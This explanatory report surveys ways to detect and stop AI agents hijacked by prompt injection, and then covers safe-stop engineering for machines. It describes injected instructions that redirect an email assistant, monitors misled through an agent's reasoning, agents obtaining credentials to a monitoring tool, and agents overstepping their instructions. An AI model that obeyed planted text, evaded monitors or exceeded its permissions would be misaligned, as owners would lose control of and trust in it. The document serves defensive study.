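A sequence model takes into account the order of the agent's tool calls. Abbasi and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, a small neural network that processes the tool names one at a time and updates a running summary. It could learn that reading a message, then immediately running a new search, then forwarding something is a sign of hijacking. On AgentDrift, it scored a randomly chosen hijacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the logistic regression.

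Both detectors learn from labelled examples of hijacked and harmless runs, which most owners don't have. They can also miss brief hijackings. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a logistic regression on six features, including the number of outside recipients and the presence of 26 suspicious keywords. On AgentDrift, it caught 90% of the hijackings in which every later step served the attacker, but only 11% of those in which the agent soon returned to its task, as Maria's assistant does, and 17% of those with a single delayed step.

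### Reading the text of each step

Pinjari and Saint-Germain's own detector, DriftNet, uses everything in the trace. It writes each step as a line of text containing the tool, the reasoning, the arguments and the result. An existing language model converts the line into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. DriftNet adds four numbers describing any email addresses and web links in the arguments, particularly whether they are outside the user's organisation and contacts.

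A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then processes all the steps together. It estimates the probability that the agent was hijacked and gives each step one of AgentDrift's four labels. Later steps can change how it labels earlier ones, which matters because a planted instruction counts as an injection point only if the agent later obeys it.

In Maria's hijacked run, the four extra numbers would all be zero at step 2, when the assistant has only read a message, but would reflect an outside address at step 4. If DriftNet labelled the steps correctly, Maria would know which message to distrust and which emails to follow up on.

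Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on 9,081 AgentDrift traces and tested it once, on 1,722 traces of tasks that were not in the training data. It caught 763 of 775 hijackings, including 99% of those in which the agent recovered and 93% of the delayed ones. In 98.7% of hijacked runs, it identified the exact step where the attack entered. It wrongly flagged 8 of 525 normal runs and 6 of 204 harmless look-alikes, but none of the 218 failed attacks.

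In 11 of the 12 hijackings that DriftNet missed, the harmful action involved no outside address or link. For example, the agent froze a bank card or moved an email to another folder. In 9 of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, which suggests a mistake in the data. Most of DriftNet's errors had scores close to 0 or 1, so lowering the alarm threshold would catch few of the missed hijackings.

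These results may not carry over to real agents, because one language model wrote all the traces. The programs that generated the traces also often invented separate sets of people for different categories, so the user's identity helps reveal a trace's category. Looking up the user is enough to classify 86.9% of the test traces correctly, compared with 55% for always answering "not hijacked". DriftNet could have used this accidental clue for its overall verdicts, but the clue can't explain how DriftNet found the right step within a trace. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it.

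### A second model that checks each action

AlignmentCheck is one of the guardrails in LlamaFirewall, Meta's free software for protecting AI agents. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page, a second language model compares the agent's actions and reasoning with the user's stated objective while the agent is working. This model is given a few worked examples in its prompt and needs no training on the owner's traces.

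In the hijacked run, Maria asked the assistant to send one report to Tom. Searching for invoices doesn't help with that, so the checker should flag the search at step 3. The assistant would then stop before any invoices left the mailbox.

In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, an AI travel agent reads a review site containing a hidden instruction and starts summarising the user's chat history. AlignmentCheck halts the agent before it can send the summary to the attacker. In Meta's *alignment check scanner tutorial*, the checker flags an agent that attaches a malicious file when it should be booking an appointment and confirming it by email. These examples show how Meta intends the check to work, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

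*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's research, reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Those figures come from a Meta dataset that outsiders can't examine. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%. That result doesn't show how much AlignmentCheck contributed, because LlamaFirewall also includes a filter that screens incoming text for attacks.

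Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) write in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta also uses LlamaFirewall in production, but they describe its alignment checks as "still experimental". Their announcement shows that a large company runs this kind of software on its own systems, but it gives no figures from live use to show how many hijackings the software has caught there.

An attacker may also be able to mislead the checker. Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's prompt without showing the checker any tool results, so that it never saw the planted text directly. But the agent's reasoning can still pass the attacker's claims on to the checker. In one AgentDrift trace, a banking agent looks up loan fees and finds a fake policy in the result. The agent then writes that "there is a security requirement" and registers the attacker as a beneficiary. A checker that trusted this reasoning might approve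 the step.

### Before the action or after the run

The detectors differ in what they need from the owner and in when they give a verdict.

| Detector | What it reads | What it learns from | When it gives a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Tool calls and results | Normal runs | After the run, in its tests |
| Counts and sequence models | Tool names, their order, lengths of results | Labelled normal and hijacked runs | After the run, in their tests |
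| DriftNet | Text of every step, user's contacts | Runs with every step labelled | After the run |
| AlignmentCheck | User's request, agent's actions and reasoning | A few examples in its prompt | During the run; can halt the agent |
| TrajAD | Task, reasoning, actions and results | Normal runs and runs with a known error | At set intervals; can halt the agent |

If Maria's company ran DriftNet on the night's logs at 07:00, the invoices would already be gone. The verdict would help with the clean-up, but detection would have taken most of the night. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running DriftNet on unfinished traces, though they have not tested this. Even that would flag the planted instruction only after the agent had taken its first hijacked action.

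Other methods intervene while the agent is running. *StepGuard* (2026) places a trained guard model in front of the agent's tools to judge each call before it runs. Another system, MELON, works out what the agent would do next if it had not received the user's task. If the agent would still take the same action, something it read is probably directing it. These methods require extra computation. The owner also needs control over the running agent, which a customer of somebody else's service may not have.

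*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can also interrupt a run, but it checks mainly for ordinary mistakes. It covers three kinds: failing the task through bad reasoning or a wrong action, wasting steps, and continuing when the task is impossible or already finished. Liu and colleagues made examples of these mistakes by inserting an error into a correct run and having a language model continue from there. The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them correct.

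When TrajAD finds an error, the agent goes back to the step before the error and tries again. That makes sense if Maria's assistant has searched for the same report three times. After a hijacking, however, the agent could read the same planted instruction again, and going back a step doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

### No physics, but a stated task

The detector on a water tank can predict the next reading because water doesn't appear or vanish. A detector watching an email assistant has no similar law for calculating the correct next step. After reading the surveyor's message, the assistant might look up Tom, open the attachment or check for a newer version, and all three could be reasonable. The detector can still estimate how unusual the next step is.

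An agent's normal work also varies much more than a pump's, which is roughly the same every day. Maria might ask her agent for one report tonight and tomorrow ask it to send 40 invoices to an outside accountant. The second request would produce a trace much like the hijacked one. A detector strict enough to stop every unfamiliar message to an outsider would interfere with her work.

The owner can also change the agent's normal behavior in an afternoon by installing a new model or adding a tool. A new model might do the same job with different calls. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. The evaluations tested changes such as new tasks, replaced tools and different prompt styles, but not a new version of the agent's model. When Abbasi and colleagues ran their own tests, detectors that relied on tool names lost their advantage once about half of the calls went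 to unfamiliar tools.

The strongest reply is that an AI agent, unlike a pump, has a task stated in words. Maria wrote her request before the assistant opened the surveyor's message, and the attacker can't edit it, so it serves the same purpose as a drone's flight plan stored out of an intruder's reach. A checker can see that sending invoices to a stranger isn't part of forwarding a report to Tom, even without knowing how Maria's assistant usually behaves.

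Abbasi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck could identify hijacked AgentDojo runs without training on AgentDojo or AgentDrift, while detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance.

Checking an agent's actions against the user's request helps more when the request is precise. "Deal with my inbox tonight" permits almost anything. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay the bill in a particular file, so the amount and payee come from the file, not the user. If a criminal has altered the bill, the payment still matches the request. To detect the change, the checker would need another source, such as the original order or a list of known suppliers. The job profiles in AEGIS supply limits of this kind.

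Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in the material it reads would not solve the problem either, because it may need to follow some of them, such as a bill's request for payment. Pinjari and Saint-Germain note that the researchers behind AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, found that most instructions in such material are harmless and helpful.

### What to log, and where

A detector can use only what the owner has recorded. For the methods above, that means:

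- the user's request, word for word, because AlignmentCheck compares every action with it;
- every tool call in order, with its full arguments and result (a list of tool names would show that Maria's assistant forwarded something, but not what or to whom);
- the user's contacts and organisation, which DriftNet needs to tell a colleague from a stranger;
- the agent's written reasoning, if its provider makes that available.

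Recording which model and tools the agent was using would also help the owner tell whether an update explains a change in behaviour.

TraceAegis takes its data from a gateway, a separate program that all the agent's tool calls pass through. It uses only the inputs, outputs and order of the calls. Liu and colleagues designed it this way because an agent's owner often can't see the agent's detailed prompts or internal reasoning.

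A gateway also keeps the log away from the agent. If Maria's assistant wrote its own log, a planted instruction could tell it to leave out steps 3 and 4, and the log would look normal, as Stuxnet's replayed readings did. The agent's credentials should therefore not let it edit the log or switch off the gateway. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the tool monitoring them.

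A gateway can't record calls that bypass it, such as those the thieves made with the tokens stolen from Drift. To catch that kind of theft, the owner also needs the access logs of the services the agent uses. Even when a call passes through the gateway, the record may not show everything the call does. The most common tool in AgentDrift's coding traces runs a command on a computer, and one command can start a program that does many things.

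The owner also has to keep the logs long enough. If OpenAI had deleted its traces after a month, it might have missed the Medicare breach.

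## Judging alarms when hijackings are rare

When a detector flags an agent, the owner has to decide whether the alarm is real. Even a detector that catches most hijackings can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because almost everything it examines is normal.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real hijackings. It depends on the detector's recall and false-positive rate, and also on prevalence, the share of all cases that are hijackings:

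precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Abbasi and colleagues apply this formula to finished sessions, each of which is one run of an agent from request to result. Their logistic regression, which counts tool calls and a few other features of a trace, had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192 on AgentDrift. Suppose 2% of a company's 1,000 sessions are hijacked. The detector catches about 15 of the 20 hijacked sessions (0.771 × 20) and also flags about 188 of the 980 normal ones (0.192 × 980). Its precision is therefore 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every hijacking it catches.

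Their sequence model, which follows the order of the calls, had a recall of 0.682 and a false-positive rate of 0.045. It would catch about 14 of the 20 hijackings and raise 44 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.24. At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst would need 34 hours to check the logistic regression's alarms and about ten hours to check the sequence model's. The company would probably accept one or two more missed hijackings to save 24 hours of work.

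Nobody knows the true prevalence, and 2% may be far too high. At 0.1%, the logistic regression's precision drops to 0.004, or one real hijacking in 250 alarms. For at least half of a detector's alarms to be real, its false-positive rate must be no higher than roughly prevalence times recall. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it must flag fewer than one normal session in 1,000.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for network intrusion detection in 2000, but it is still easy to miss in published results. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies agents that fail without an attacker. It reports precision of 0.97 or more, but 87% of its test runs were failures. At a 10% false-positive rate, its combined detector would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1% did. The paper recommends setting the threshold based on how many alerts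 a team can handle.

### What the usual tests hide

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues' own logistic regression would have a precision of 0.80 instead of 0.076 on a test set that was half hijackings, with no change to the detector.

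Precision also depends on how many normal sessions resemble hijackings. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary AgentDrift runs but 39% of the harmless look-alikes, such as a summary that mentions a money transfer. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all the normal sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all look-alikes. A firm whose agents often send invoices to outside accountants would probably see precision nearer the lower figure.

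Unfamiliar tools also cause false alarms. The sequence model no longer outperforms the logistic regression once about half the calls go to such tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name, the sequence model flagged 74% of harmless runs, up from 4.5%. Hiding some names at random during training kept this false-positive rate at 7% or below.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked a hijacked AgentDojo run above a harmless one only 47% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The same designs scored 74% to 99.6% when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so hijacked and harmless AgentDojo traces differ in ways a detector can learn.

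These detectors partly learn patterns that come from how the data was made. The string "2026" appears in 74% of AgentDrift's normal training runs and under 5% of its hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A detector that reads the text can therefore score almost perfectly on either benchmark without recognising a hijacking. Some of the trained detectors also rely on a feature that an attacker can influence, so their recall could be much lower against a determined attacker.

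Meta's language-model monitor, AlignmentCheck, needed no training on either benchmark and ranked AgentDojo runs correctly 93% of the time. That figure may be slightly high, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo. Even with that ranking accuracy, most of the monitor's alarms would be false under its released decision rule. The table assumes 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked.

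| Model running AlignmentCheck | Benchmark | Hijackings caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 18 | 170 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 17 | 217 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 18 | 37 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 17 | 307 | 0.054 |

Changing the model cut false alarms by more than three quarters on AgentDojo but raised them by about 40% on AgentDrift. Neither benchmark gives an owner a usable false-positive rate, so the owner has to measure it on the company's own agents.

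The study says little about speed, because the detectors scored sessions that had already finished.

### Interrupting a run in progress

A detector that can stop a running agent checks it many times per run, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags a share f of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, then

share of harmless runs interrupted = 1 − (1 − f)^n

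where n is the number of checks. A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it would interrupt about 40% of harmless runs with 50 checks each.

In practice, a detector's errors tend to cluster in the same runs, so slightly fewer runs are flagged than if the errors were independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector that checks each of an agent's calls for signs that the agent is about to leak information. At a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, independent errors would have appeared in 69% of runs, but flags actually appeared in 59%. Only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks.

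Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that screen tool results before the agent reads them, and measured their effect on whole tasks. One widely used detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of harmless results on AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. The best, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 harmless results, and caught 82% of the planted instructions at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

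At the same 1% level, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, an older benchmark that supplied some of its training data, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. False-positive rates carried over between the study's two agent benchmarks much better than detection rates did. This helps owners, who usually have many harmless tool results to test a detector on but few real attacks.

An alarm also has to come at the right moment. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on generated coding-agent runs with the first harmful step marked. It measured the share of the harmful runs each detector flagged that were flagged at that step or within the next three. A set of 847 pattern rules had a recall of 86%, but only 23% of its detections fell in that window, about what random timing would give. More than three quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything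 wrong, yet an ordinary recall score counts those as successes. Detectors that judged the meaning of the agent's actions did about four times as well on timing.

How early an alarm must come depends on when the harm happens. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies an attack on teams of agents that takes effect only after the run ends. Its detector flagged 99.1% of the unsafe runs, a median of six steps after the attack began, and nearly always in time to abort. An alarm after six steps would have been too late for Maria's email assistant, which sent the invoices one step after searching for them.

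Some monitors accumulate evidence over several tasks, as the cumulative-sum test does with sensor readings. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed 48 recorded sequences of AgentDojo tasks through two such monitors. One stopped 31 sequences after an average of 2.7 tasks, and the other stopped 25 after an average of 2.4. The remaining sequences ran to the end without being stopped, so the averages leave out the slowest cases.

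Checking also takes time when nothing is wrong. *CAITLYN* (2026) reports that its detector takes 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per inspection, while simple pattern rules took less than a millisecond but detected very little. With *AgentSentry* (2026), which runs extra tests on what is driving the agent's next action, harmless tasks took 38 seconds on average instead of 17. A delay of about 20 seconds per task hardly matters for an agent working through the night.

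### Alarms in live deployments

Few companies publish how many alarms their agents set off. The best-known figures come from Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform runs AI agents for other businesses. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a conference talk given by Rittinghouse and Huang in March 2026, describes a system that reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers wrote.

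According to an unsigned summary of the transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the system compares each session's data use with what is normal for that user, agent and customer organisation. It looks at how often the agent queries the database, how much it reads, and whether it opens sensitive fields that agents rarely use. The system needs about 14 days to learn what is normal for a new agent and raises many false alarms until then. The team also tried scoring the complexity of the agents' database queries, but dropped this because complexity mostly reflected how the agent was designed.

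Fewer than 30 alerts a day is manageable. Even if all were false, the system would wrongly flag fewer than one prompt in 60,000. But the summary gives neither precision nor recall, and a detector that misses most hijackings also produces few alerts. The system processes sessions in batches and takes 12 to 24 hours to raise an alert, so an invoice agent hijacked at 02:00 could keep paying a criminal until that afternoon or later.

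Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that approves or blocks the riskier actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the model blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. At those rates, if one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, about 17% of the model's blocks would be correct. The 52 cases are uninstructed actions rather than hijackings, and there are so few that the true miss rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

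OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent may work freely. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven actions were dangerous.

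The reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It denied 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving actions it should have denied.

### A person or an automatic pause

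An owner can have each alarm pause the agent automatically or go to a person who decides what to do. Human review is slow at night, and there is only weak evidence that it works well even when someone is at the keyboard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

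In Anthropic's test of its own product, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with dangerous commands being rare, since somebody who has just seen 50 harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless too. The testers were not working on their own code, however, so they had less to lose than an owner would.

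Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person can also check with the supplier before a payment goes out. Such checks are different from approving every action as it comes up, and they work best when alarms are few and the reviewer has time for each one.

Automatic pausing acts within seconds, but every false alarm interrupts real work. At a precision of 0.076, it pauses about twelve agents that haven't been hijacked for each one that has. That is worthwhile if a pause delays an invoice until morning and a hijacking empties the account, but not if the agents answer emergency calls.

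### Cheap responses at low thresholds

The owner can respond to a weak signal with a small, reversible step and reserve severe responses, such as cancelling the agent's credentials, for much stronger evidence.

Coding agents already work roughly this way. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to find a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three consecutive blocks or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and escalates to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. The limits in OpenAI's *Auto-review* are three consecutive denials, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

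*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the same idea in the operating system. Its defence, Argus, usually cuts off only the offending program or network connection and lets the agent carry on. Across four models, Argus lowered the task completion rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The loss was small even for a model on which Argus raised comparatively many false alarms.

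The drawback is that a hijacked agent keeps running. The planted instruction may still be in its context, and each further attempt to follow it is another chance for the detector to miss. The limits on repeated denials reduce this risk but do not remove it. Some actions also can't be made reversible. An owner can hold an email for an hour, but can't recall it once it is sent.

If severe responses are reserved for high scores, a quiet hijacking may never trigger one. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Salesforce plans to end sessions or revoke access automatically only when a session's behaviour is "statistically impossible", and only after an exercise in which its own staff attack the system.

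Owners can also save the stricter checks for the actions that matter most. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, points out that more false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Hijackings can also make up a larger share of the sessions checked this way. If 20% of the sessions that pay a new supplier were hijackings, the logistic regression's precision on those sessions would be 0.50 instead of 0.076. That assumes its error rates stay the same, which is optimistic because paying a new supplier looks suspicious even when it is harmless. At the 39% false-positive rate it had on look-alikes, the precision would be 0.33.

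### Combining signals

Alarms from two detectors can be more convincing than an alarm from one if the detectors make different mistakes. The table shows what would happen in the same 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, if the owner acted only when both the logistic regression and the sequence model raised an alarm, or when either did. The figures apply only if the two detectors' errors are independent.

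| Rule | Hijackings caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression alone | 15 | 188 | 0.08 |
| Sequence model alone | 14 | 44 | 0.24 |
| Both must flag | 11 | 8 | 0.55 |
| Either may flag | 19 | 224 | 0.08 |

Requiring both detectors to flag a session gives alarms that an owner could act on, but misses nearly half the hijackings. Accepting a flag from either detector catches almost all of them, with more false alarms than before. An owner could use both rules, for instance by holding a payment when either detector flags a session and cancelling the agent's credentials only when both do.

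Those two detectors would do worse than this when combined. They share several features, and both flag the harmless look-alikes more often than ordinary runs, so they will often be wrong about the same session. Auto mode also combines two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the share of missed oversteps from 6.6% to 17%.

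A badly combined set of detectors can perform worse than the best detector in it. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, compared an ensemble with a single detector. At 1% prevalence, the ensemble's precision was 0.13 and the single detector's was 0.57, because the ensemble had more than nine times the false-positive rate.

Signals are more likely to be independent when they come from different places. Anthropic uses one check to screen what Claude Code reads and another to screen what it does. The check on actions never sees the tool results, so text planted in them can't influence it directly. For the invoice agent, a trace detector might flag an unusual payment while the bank separately reports that the account number doesn't match the supplier's name, which an attacker can't prevent just by fooling the agent.

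## Stopping a vehicle, drone or plant safely

An owner who acts on an alarm has to stop the agent, but stopping a machine at the wrong moment or in the wrong place can do more harm than the intruder would have done. Engineers therefore choose a safe state in advance, which is the condition they put a machine into when they can no longer trust it to operate. The safe state depends on the machine.

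Cutting the power to a metal press makes it safe, provided something holds up its ram. A nuclear reactor is much harder to stop safely, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, at first about 6% of full power, and needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck, but the tsunami that followed knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

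A car can stop within seconds, but stopping in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. Driving on to the hard shoulder is usually safer. An aircraft can at best circle until its fuel or battery runs low, and then it has to come down.

A hijacked machine is easier to stop safely if little of it has to keep working to reach the safe state. A press needs almost nothing, but a car needs its steering, its sensors and most of its control software, and the intruder may have altered that software.

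### Cutting the power now or later

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for industrial machines. *Stop Categories*, from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises them, and *Stop Category*, from the sensor company wenglor, also lists the ones an owner may use in an emergency.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | Allowed in an emergency |
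|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine down, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine down | On | No |

A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts. If the stop button cuts the power directly, it works whatever the control software is doing. But a heavy machine can keep moving for some time without power, and Schneider Electric, which makes industrial drives, warns people to stay out of the area until the machine has stopped.

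Suppose a large circular saw takes 20 seconds to coast to a halt, but only 3 seconds if its motor brakes it. A category 1 stop is then 17 seconds faster, as long as the motor brakes as commanded. If an intruder controls the motor, the blade may not slow down at all. Many designs therefore include a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whatever the blade's speed. With the timer set to 4 seconds, the blade would at worst run at full speed for 4 seconds and then coast for 20, which is 4 seconds longer than if the power were cut immediately.

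A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a hijacked controller could start them again. Schneider Electric notes that the choice of category depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine.

### A second controller that only handles safety

Safety controllers like those in the Triton case work separately from a plant's normal controllers. Each safety controller has its own sensors and its own valve or switch for shutting the process down.

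A safety controller with its own float switch protects a water tank even when an intruder raises the tank's set level, a change that physics-based detectors miss. If the switch shows that the water is too high, the controller closes the inlet, whether the order to keep filling came from an intruder, a careless engineer or the owner. Safety controllers don't need to detect a hijacking, but they also don't prevent harm that stays within their limits, such as an intruder spoiling a batch of chemicals at a safe temperature and pressure.

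The benefit of a second controller depends on how separate it really is:

chance of defeating both = chance of defeating the normal controller × chance of then defeating the safety controller

If an intruder has a 10% chance of defeating each of two controllers, and defeating one doesn't help with the other, the chance of defeating both is 1%. If engineers program both controllers from the same laptop, an intruder who defeats the first might have a 50% chance of defeating the second, which would raise the chance of defeating both to 5%. The Triton intruders reached the safety controllers through the engineers' workstation.

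A safety controller can also stop a plant needlessly when a sensor breaks. Plants often have three sensors for the same measurement and shut down when any two of them show danger. One faulty sensor then can't stop the plant by itself or prevent a necessary stop.

### Stops triggered by silence

Somebody has to press an emergency button, so engineers can instead design an unattended machine to run only while it keeps receiving a signal.

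The oldest version is the dead man's switch, a pedal or handle that a train driver has to keep operating. If the driver collapses, the train brakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires something similar on machinery that runs on rails underground, which has to stop if its driver no longer controls its movement.

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that runs down continuously, and the control program has to keep resetting it, perhaps ten times a second. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer or switches off its outputs.

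A heartbeat extends the idea over a network. A supervising computer sends the machine a short message at regular intervals, and the machine goes to its safe state when the messages stop. The machine can also send heartbeats back, so that its owner learns when they stop arriving.

Suppose a driverless cart moves boxes around a warehouse at night. It receives a heartbeat every h seconds. It tolerates m missing heartbeats in a row, and brakes when the next one is missing too. Then

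longest time before braking = (m + 1) × h

With a heartbeat every second and two permitted misses, the cart starts to brake at most 3 seconds after the link fails. The delay is longest when the link fails immediately after a heartbeat arrives, because the cart then misses heartbeats at 1 and 2 seconds and brakes when it misses the third. If the link fails just before a heartbeat is due, the cart brakes after little more than 2 seconds. At 2 metres a second, it can travel 6 metres before it starts to brake, plus its braking distance.

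Shorter intervals stop the cart sooner but cause more false stops. If the radio loses a share p of heartbeats at random, then

false stops per day ≈ heartbeats per day × p^(m + 1)

If the radio loses 1% of heartbeats, the cart with two permitted misses makes about 0.086 false stops in a day of 86,400 seconds, or one every 12 days. The table compares other settings. Its last column shows what happens when the cart passes behind a steel rack and loses its signal for 1.8 seconds.

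| Interval | Permitted misses | Longest time before braking | False stops from random losses | 1.8 seconds without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 3 seconds | One every 12 days | Keeps going |
| 0.5 seconds | 2 | 1.5 seconds | One every 6 days | Stops |
| 0.1 seconds | 2 | 0.3 seconds | About six a week | Stops |
| 1 second | 1 | 2 seconds | Eight or nine a day | Usually stops |
| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 3 seconds | Practically none | Keeps going |

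Halving the heartbeat interval doubles the number of false stops, because twice as many heartbeats can be lost. Allowing one fewer missed heartbeat multiplies the number of false stops by 100. The last row seems to improve on the first with no drawback, since it has the same 3-second limit and almost no false stops.

A short time limit on lost contact avoids needless stops only if radio losses are random. They usually come in bursts, and the cart stops whenever a burst lasts longer than the limit. An owner who needs the cart to brake within 1.5 seconds must either accept a stop for every 1.8-second gap or improve the radio coverage. If a rack causes such a gap each time the cart passes, and the cart passes it 12 times a night, the cart will stop 12 times a night.

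### An intruder who keeps the heartbeat going

A heartbeat limits how long a machine runs after somebody cuts it off from its owner, but not how long a hijacker can control it if the heartbeats continue. A thief with the owner's credentials can send heartbeats along with every other command. An intruder who has altered the cart's software doesn't need to touch the radio link, so the owner's genuine heartbeats keep arriving while the cart carries boxes to the wrong door. Signing each heartbeat with a secret key prevents a stranger with a transmitter from forging one, but it doesn't stop either of these attackers.

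Once some other method has detected the hijacking, the owner can still stop the cart by having the supervising computer stop sending heartbeats. The cart should then brake within 3 seconds. An intruder can't prevent this by blocking the owner's messages, because that also stops the heartbeats. But the intruder can prevent it by sending substitute heartbeats or by rewriting the software that counts missing ones. The risk of rewriting is a good reason to put the timer in a separate safety controller.

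### Europe's rules for machines that drive themselves

The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 already requires self-propelled, remote-controlled machines to stop if they receive no validation signal within a specified time. Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027, and adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts and warehouse robots. The regulation does not cover aircraft, ships or ordinary road vehicles, except for machinery mounted on them.

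The main addition is a "supervisory function" in section 3.2.4 of the regulation's third annex. HMS Networks, which sells communication equipment for such machines, says a supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely. Computer & Automation's *Forced to act* says the function must also let the supervisor stop and restart the machine safely, or move it to a position where it poses no danger. The machine must not operate unless the function is active.

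So the regulation does not allow an owner to leave a driverless forklift running without a means of remote supervision. But it sets no time limit for stopping the forklift, and a supervisor has no reason to stop it if all the information they see looks normal.

The regulation also covers safe states. Lifting machines must not let a load fall freely when the power fails, so stopping one safely takes more than cutting the power. Owners must be able to isolate a machine from its energy sources, but some circuits may stay connected, for example to hold parts in place. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning sound or light. This may protect people nearby, but it won't alert an owner who is too far away to see or hear it.

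### What a drone does when it loses its link

Drones lose contact with their operators often enough that The Register (2010) called it "a routine event" that seldom has serious consequences. The autopilot usually has instructions for this case. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, can react when it has received no heartbeat from the ground station for a set time, by default 5 seconds. Owners generally choose between three responses:

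- The drone can hold its position or circle. This gives the link time to recover, but uses up the battery.
- It can return to its launch point, which its owner has presumably kept clear. It needs a correct position and enough charge for the journey.
- It can land where it is. This ends the flight soonest, but there may be a road or a lake underneath.

Owners can combine them, for instance by having the drone hold for 30 seconds, then return, and land early if the battery runs low.

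These responses suit a broken radio better than a hijacking. A drone that is receiving false satellite signals may fly to the wrong place when it tries to return. If a hijacker has a working link to the drone, it won't start any of these responses, because it hasn't lost contact.

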